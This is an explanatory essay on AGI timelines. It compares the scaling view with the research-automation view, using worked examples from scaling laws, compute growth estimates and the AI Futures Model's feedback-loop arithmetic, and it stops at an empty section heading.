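# Whether AGI timelines depend on general-purpose models or on specialised breakthroughs

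## What AGI timelines measure, and what counts as general or specialised

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, from reading a contract to learning an unfamiliar job. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach that level, or some other stated milestone. AI companies, academics and professional forecasters all publish timelines, and the dates run from the present year into the next century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how AI will get there. Some forecasters expect today's general-purpose language models, such as Claude and GPT, to keep improving until they qualify. Others expect a single specialised ability to come first and speed up the rest, or think someone still has to invent a new kind of system. But much of the spread exists because people are forecasting different events.

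### How the definition moves the date

OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people would probably look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI did not make this a formal claim in its launch materials.

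The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, uses a different test. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel said 2050, assuming it happens this century. Brockman and that expert could agree on everything Astra can do and still give dates decades apart, because "most work" and "every occupation, at a capped price" are very different thresholds.

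Wording alone can also change the answer. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median estimate was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The 69-year gap is odd because a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. At least part of the gap seems to come from how the questions were framed, so neither number deserves much weight on its own.

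A definition of AGI can also be too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this criticism of the AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The question includes robotics, where progress lags, but not pursuing a goal over a long period or having new scientific insights. A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

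### Ten abilities, equally weighted

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to settle this argument with a score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive skills. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by analysing a century of test results to see which skills rise and fall together across people. The score covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

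| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Extend a list of numbers, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
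| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in two abilities and zero in another, an unevenness that researchers call jaggedness. The scores are now out of date, but the pattern is still informative.

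The score weights each ability equally, so remembering last week's conversation counts as much as all of mathematics. Once a model has 10 out of 10 for mathematics, proving more theorems can't raise its score. Equal weights are sensible for comparing a machine with an educated adult, but poor for guessing when AI will transform science or the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues say openly that they leave economic impact to others and exclude physical skills.

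*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits several AGI definitions, credits this one with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that a developer cannot pass by excelling at a favourable few. It also finds that the score does not test whether ability carries over to unfamiliar conditions, leaves out autonomous action, and does not settle whether performance that depends on prompting should count. In a note attached to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives even odds of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028. That is over twenty years earlier than the expert panel's 2050, though the two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other.

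### A timeline is a distribution

A careful timeline gives a probability for every date. The single year in headlines is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. (Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.) When a forecast has such a long tail of late dates, the most likely single year is normally earlier than the median, which is why the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two separately.

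Some forecasts are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. On these figures, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%, and the unconditional median is some years after 2050.

The AI Futures Project has largely given up forecasting "AGI" and uses more exact milestones, including two that come up often in this debate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as existing once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly at the point where the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than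 have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. The two milestones differ mostly in what the group calls research taste, meaning the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a concrete test, the group asks whether the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it were dropped into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. This is a stricter bar than AGI, which only has to match capable humans.

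An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher could in principle exist while AI remained mediocre at law or music. Reaching Top-Expert-Dominating AI from there requires some link between skill at AI research and skill at everything else, which the group concedes it models only very roughly. Much of the dispute over routes to AGI is about this link. Other timelines are for different events. The blogger Zvi lists several, including the first effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

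### How developers build a current model

Today's language models start as transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, the network updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens before it, a step called attention. After the last layer, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable values called weights, which are random at first.

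Pretraining comes next. The model predicts the next token, and the training program scores the prediction as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A confident right answer scores close to zero, and a confident wrong one scores high. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the score, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model picks up some chemistry and French without a separate course in either, because the text contains both and both help with prediction. Most of a model's breadth comes from this stage.

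In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, noted that by October 2025 all major general-purpose models went through this stage. That year the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%, and they say that such gains came largely without bigger training runs. Checkable answers are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in most office work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, offers this as one explanation for why models improved so much faster in mathematics and programming.

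Performance also depends on how people use the finished model. It can write out intermediate steps before answering, and writing more of them tends to improve the answer but costs more. It can also act as an agent, with surrounding software, often called a harness, that carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and lets it choose the next step until the task is done. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so whatever the model "learns" during a task is kept as text that the harness feeds back to it. This helps explain GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage.

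Forecasters call this recipe, a large transformer pretrained on broad data and then trained by reinforcement learning, the current paradigm.

### General, specialised and in between

A general-purpose model is a single model, trained on broad data, that people use for many kinds of task. A specialised system has a design, data or training that serves one domain. Two examples from Google DeepMind are AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Neither can do tasks outside its domain, such as drafting an email. The label describes the range of tasks a system can do rather than how well it does them, since AlphaGo beat the best human players. The label doesn't depend on architecture either, as AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, just as many general-purpose models do.

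Many systems are partly general and partly specialised. A developer can give a general model extra training on legal documents, or connect it to a search engine or a chemistry simulator. The software used to run a model can also affect how general it appears. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI in an unfamiliar game with no instructions, and human testers solve nearly all of its games. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, though it was already useful on research mathematics. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this contrast scandalous. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a custom setup. According to Business Standard, the model was identical in both runs, but the custom setup let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

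Live Science reports researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores owe more to heavy optimisation than to general intelligence. That seems a little harsh when the addition is the ability to remember its own reasoning, which helps with almost any long task. A solver written for ARC's puzzles would help with nothing else. An addition's usefulness outside the test is a better guide to whether it counts as general ability than the fact that someone added it. Even so, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, does not accept the result as proof of AGI, because the benchmark's games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

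A thousand specialised systems could together cover everything a person can do. The collection might qualify as AGI if the test is a list of jobs, but it would fail if the test is whether skill in one field helps with a new one.

### Three questions that people run together

Published forecasts show that these are three separate questions: whether progress is smooth or uneven, whether one domain can change how and when all the others advance, and whether something will replace the current paradigm. People often mistakenly treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

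Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that massively scaled-up versions of current systems could plausibly automate all or almost all of AI research. He also thought those systems might have real limitations, notably in learning continually and in learning from little data, and expected paradigm shifts to follow soon after automation. His timeline is short, with AI research as the decisive domain and a new paradigm developed with AI's help. Khoja and Hiscott's timeline is also short but involves no decisive domain or new paradigm. They start from GPT-5's very uneven profile and argue that mostly ordinary research and engineering will fill in the gaps.

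AGI could require breakthroughs and still arrive soon. The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, describes a slow scenario and a fast one, both of which require further inventions on the scale of the transformer or of reasoning models. In the slow scenario, one arrives every few years, and AGI has not arrived by 2035. In the fast scenario, at least one arrives each year, and AGI could come around the end of 2028. AI itself may affect the rate of invention.

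A forecast can rise smoothly even when the forecaster expects a sudden jump in ability. If AGI needs one invention, with a 5% chance of appearing in any given year, progress would be abrupt when the invention appeared. But the probability that it has appeared after *n* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises gradually to 40% after ten years and 64% after twenty. Kokotajlo makes the same point about jumps whose date nobody knows. A smooth forecast curve is therefore no evidence that the forecaster expects smooth progress.

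Most published positions are close to one of four views, though few people hold any of them in pure form. The scaling view is that general-purpose models built with current methods will reach AGI as developers add computing power, data and training. The research-first view is that AI that can do AI research will come before AGI and determine the timing of everything else. The replacement view is that AGI requires a different kind of system because language models lack something essential, such as lasting learning from experience or a world model (an internal model that predicts the results of actions). The domain-by-domain view is that developers will assemble general ability slowly, one field at a time, because each field needs its own data, tools and ways of checking the work.

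## The view that general-purpose models will reach AGI by scaling

People who hold the scaling view expect researchers to keep finding new techniques, but they don't think AGI depends on any particular one. They count mainly on more computing power, or compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions a computer performs.

### The bitter lesson

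Much of the case goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more compute eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton describes a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

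The explanation rests mostly on the falling price of compute. During a single research project the price hardly changes, so adding expert knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a longer period compute becomes vastly cheaper. Search and learning can use all the additional compute, but hand-built knowledge can't, and it often makes a system less able to benefit from them.

"The Bitter Lesson" supports the scaling view less than its admirers sometimes suggest. The successful systems Sutton describes used general methods, but most were specialised, and the program that beat Kasparov could only play chess. The scaling view also assumes that one network trained on broad data will pick up abilities that would otherwise take many separate systems. Sutton doesn't claim this in the essay, and he later became a critic of language models.

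### Why predicting text might be enough

The essayist Gwern claimed that general-purpose models will reach AGI by scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The "strong" version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data at once. In the "weak" version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, though each part scales.

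The argument for the strong version is based on how a network's prediction error falls during pretraining. A network that guesses characters at random has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7 bits, by Gwern's estimate. To close the remaining gap, the network would have to learn everything it still fails to understand, such as whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer.

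With enough examples, the most compact way for a network to predict the answers to sums is to have a component that can add. A network can store tens of thousands of answers in the space it would need to represent addition, but it can't store the answer to every sum on the internet.

Gwern admits that this argument once seemed logically impeccable but unconvincing. The necessary text might not exist, or networks might use all their capacity on surface detail. GPT-3 was persuasive because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

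### Amodei's short list

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote down a similar hypothesis in 2017 and restated it in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei thinks clever techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable in a very large network.

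Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning is another. Amodei says that reinforcement learning scales in the same way. Scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, and Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. Patel objected that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the one for pretraining. Amodei cited other companies' published contest results, but the evidence for the wider range of tasks is internal to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

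Amodei gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will be a "country of geniuses in a data center", with abilities at or above the level of Nobel laureates, and roughly even odds that this will take one to three years. This is a higher bar than AGI. He assigns about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to the possibility that skill at checkable tasks won't fully carry over to work such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

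### The scaling law, with numbers

The best-known evidence that pretraining improves predictably comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, meaning the average of −log *p* over all tokens, with natural logarithms.
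- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A and α set how much loss comes from the model's limited size and how fast it shrinks as N grows. The values are 406.4 and 0.34.
- B and β do the same for limited training data, with values of 410.7 and 0.28.

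Doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18%, but neither affects E.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

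Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP here. A developer could use ten times as much by multiplying N and D by √10 each, giving 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss would fall to 1.86, and the geometric average probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%.

Those constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the exponents had made the fit worse.

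| | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants, Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original constants, ten times the compute | 1.690 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| Re-estimated constants, Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Re-estimated constants, ten times the compute | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

The formula still held, and the new constants agree better with the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used, about 20 tokens per parameter. But with these constants, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.25, so there is less loss left for scaling to remove.

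The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But developers often train a smaller model on far more tokens than this ratio would give, because a small model is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

### Effective compute and how it produces dates

Developers can now scale reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning as well as pretraining. This helps explain why pretraining runs grew more slowly for a while. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, companies had run short of chips and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

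Forecasters account for better software as well as more hardware by using a quantity called effective compute, which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If new methods need a third of the compute to reach a given ability, and the developer also uses five times as much compute, effective compute rises fifteenfold.

Growth in training compute is fairly well measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that it has been about 5× a year for leading language models since 2020. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of between roughly 3× and 4× a year, one of them Amodei's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

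If no particular invention stands in the way, forecasting AGI means estimating when effective compute will be high enough. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* does this for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would transform the economy. It combines projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress with an estimate of the compute required, and produces a probability for each year. If, for illustration, AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, reaching it would take about three and a half years at 15× growth a year, or a little over two at 50×. If it needs 100 million times as much, both times double. Nobody has measured the requirement, so it can easily affect the forecast more than the growth rate does.

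Another method is to extrapolate ability directly, without guessing how much compute AGI needs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The forecaster still has to guess which score would count as AGI.

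Both methods can mislead if hardware and software progress depend on each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. That gain grows with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The 72% figure is shaky because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10²³. But if the general pattern holds, some of what looks like steady software progress comes from larger training runs and would slow if they stopped growing.

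### Why general models might absorb specialised ones

Every intellectual job draws on some of the same skills, such as reading carefully, planning, writing code and noticing mistakes. On the scaling view, a model that improves at these improves in every field. Amodei's main example is the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of internet text, and could continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a crude linear regression nobody had taught it. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as developers extend it from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. Even robots might benefit from training on video games and computer screens.

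Another argument for general models is commercial. Amodei gave Patel a round-number example in which a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and earns $4 billion. A general model can earn that from programmers, banks and drug companies together, and an improved version reaches all of them at once, while a specialised developer has to recover its costs from one field. This is a good reason to expect general models to take over work that depends on broad reasoning, but the argument is weaker where a small system with unusual data does the job cheaply.

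Patel asked why, if models generalise so well, companies pay for custom training environments that teach them to use Slack or Excel. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to provide variety rather than cover every skill, just as pretraining text never had to cover every possible sentence. His answer is coherent, but developers would buy the same environments if each one taught only its own skill, so the spending doesn't show whether the training generalises.

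### A lower loss does not name the abilities

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from better prediction to greater ability. The scaling law gives a loss of 1.86 for the larger model in the example, but it doesn't show what that model can do. Gwern concedes this in an essay, answering "I don't know" to the question of what a further drop in loss would bring and adding that nobody else seems to know either.

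Average loss also doesn't show which abilities a model has gained. Gwern estimates that a model that learns to always match "she" to a woman's name, instead of guessing, lowers its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Useful reasoning might affect even fewer characters. A tiny fall in loss could therefore reflect an important new ability or just a better memory for obscure facts.

*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a sceptical post from the GPT-3 era, predicted that bigger models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. That looks badly wrong now that GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics in the ten-ability score. But much of the improvement in mathematics came after developers added reinforcement learning, so the post may have been closer to the truth about models trained only to predict text.

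Defenders of scaling can reasonably reply that a lower loss usually brings broad improvement, even if nobody can say in advance which abilities will emerge. One piece of evidence is Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but divided it better between model size and training data, and did better across a large range of tasks. Reinforcement learning also rewards success at tasks directly, so developers no longer depend on abilities appearing as a by-product. Amodei points to a series of supposed barriers, such as grasping meaning or reasoning, that models overcame as they grew.

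These replies make continued broad progress likely, but they don't show that the scaling law predicts abilities. Much still depends on whether training models on tasks with checkable answers also improves their performance on tasks without them.

### Data, power and money

Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens and 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 35 times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest training run publicly known in mid-2026, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grows 5× a year, developers would reach that level in a little over two years. They would then need nearly all the good text available, which Epoch estimates at about 300 trillion tokens and expects to be exhausted between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very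 weak) training scaling laws*, points out that a shortage of text would stop developers from exploiting the scaling law without disproving it.

Developers can get around some of this by training on text written by models and by using reinforcement learning, which needs tasks more than text. Epoch AI thinks better data may already account for most software progress.

The length of training runs is another limit. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up the difference, that growth would slow from 5× a year to about 3×.

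The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Amodei estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that the figure would triple each year, to about 300 in 2029. That is enough electricity for roughly twice as many homes as the United States has. At his price of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

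Spending has kept up so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. As of June, the largest cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

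Part of this growth can't last, because AI developers have expanded faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. Total compute capacity grew 2.6× in the past year. If training compute slowed to that rate and software kept improving at 3×, the 10,000-fold increase in the earlier example would take about four and a half years instead of three and a half. It would take longer if software progress slowed too.

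Amodei accepts that the trend will end. Compute is growing about 3× a year across the industry, while even an economy boosted by AI might grow only 10–20%, so growth in compute spending must eventually slow to the economy's pace. Forecasters who rely on scaling should therefore put much of their probability on AGI arriving in the next several years, while compute is still growing quickly. After that, each further tenfold increase in compute will take much longer.

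## The view that automating AI research will set the date

Growth in compute will slow eventually, but AI progress need not slow with it if AI takes over the work of improving AI. On the research-first view, skill at AI research matters more than any other ability because it produces the others. A model that became the best AI researcher could help build models that are better at law, chemistry and AI research itself, so it would affect more fields than a model that became the world's best lawyer.

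### From I. J. Good to *AI 2027*

The statistician I. J. Good made the core argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes the version familiar from science fiction, in which AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it crosses some threshold.

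Recent versions of the argument require a machine to excel only at AI research, whereas Good's had to beat people at everything before the process could start. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, the AI Futures Project imagined a company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own research and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast behind the scenario listed milestones in research ability. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then shortened that time to account for the speed-up they expected from AI. For example, a step that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes research ten times faster.

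The group replaced this method in December 2025 and explained why in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The old model implicitly assumed that software doesn't get harder to improve, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. These and other corrections moved the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. The new model, usually called the AI Futures Model, divides the route into automated coding, research taste and a feedback loop.

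### Automating the code

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The forecasters start from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measures time horizons for coding, and the forecasters extend its trend until it reaches a length at which they think coding would be fully automated.

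They then adjust the trend. Growth in chips, money and staff may slow, which would flatten it, while help from AI would steepen it. The trend might also steepen on its own, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon. When Daniel Kokotajlo switched from a steepening curve to a plain exponential one, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later.

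Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough, either. Eli Lifland estimated around 125 years of human work, which another member of the team considered overkill. Partly because of such disagreements, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added methods based on revenue and coding uplift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If uplift were 1.5 today and the excess over 1 doubled every six months, uplift would reach 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months.

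Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI does, and s is how many times faster AI does it. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster. The AI's part then takes 8% of the original time and the rest still takes 20%, so the whole job takes 28% of the original time and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the whole job would go only five times faster. Once AI is fast, expanding the share of work it can do helps more than making it faster still.

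In AI research, much of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Amdahl's law is a little too strict, because a team with abundant coding labour can choose experiments that need fewer chips. The AI Futures Model allows for some of this substitution. But according to a reader's summary in the discussion of the model, the forecasters are very unsure how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times the normal rate.

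### Automating research taste

The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs research taste as well as coding skill. In the model, research output is the rate at which the company can run experiments multiplied by how much it learns from each one. Better taste therefore raises output even if the company gets no additional chips.

The model assigns the median human researcher a research taste of 1 and the best researcher in a thousand a taste of 3.7, which means the best learns 3.7 times as much as the median from the same experiments. In the model, AI replaces the weakest researchers first, which hardly changes the company's average taste. Progress speeds up once AI surpasses the strongest researchers.

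The evidence for these numbers is thin. To estimate how fast AI's taste improves, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. A survey with only 12 responses supports their assumption about how much more the best researchers contribute. They also had to extend the curve far beyond the human range. As a reader pointed out, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have ideas roughly 50 times better, and nobody knows whether ideas that good exist.

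Some researchers expect AI to finish the first stage but not the second. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. Good ideas would become more valuable because everyone could carry them out. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

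### The feedback loop

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Better software then lets the company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more effort.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, summarised the balance between these forces in one number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency (the software part of effective compute) doubles when the total research input to date doubles. A common equation for its growth, which the AI Futures Model also uses, is:

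dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

- S is software efficiency, and dS/dt is how fast it rises.
- R is research output per year.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this equation, r = 1/β.

When people do the research, R doesn't depend directly on S. If AI tools double R once and then stop improving, efficiency eventually gains r extra doublings, and its growth returns to the earlier rate. The timelines model for *AI 2027* wrongly treated a permanent doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of the growth rate.

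When AI does the research, R rises with S. In the simplest case, doubling efficiency doubles research output on the same chips. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(1−β), so it rises over time if β is below 1, or equivalently if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes six months, the next few take the following times.

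| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 15 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 90 months |

With r at 2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months. That can't happen, so r must fall as software approaches its limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. With r below 1, AI still improves itself, but the effect fades.

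In the median case of *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an r of about 2. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves, equivalent to an r of about 0.8. The newer model counts doublings of AI's research speed-up instead of software efficiency, but the arithmetic is the same. An explosion, with doublings getting faster, was the central case in April 2025 but occurred in 38% of the simulations by December.

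Progress can still be fast with an r below 1, because companies keep buying chips. AI might also speed up chip design and manufacturing, which the model leaves out. Largely because of that omission, Lifland put the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

Critics think the feedback will be weaker. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The writer Ramez Naam adds that faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. These are reasons for doubt, but r can still be above 1 if ideas get harder to find slowly enough. That rate is hard to estimate from past data because research staff and experiment compute have grown together, which makes it difficult to separate their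 contributions to the improvement.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

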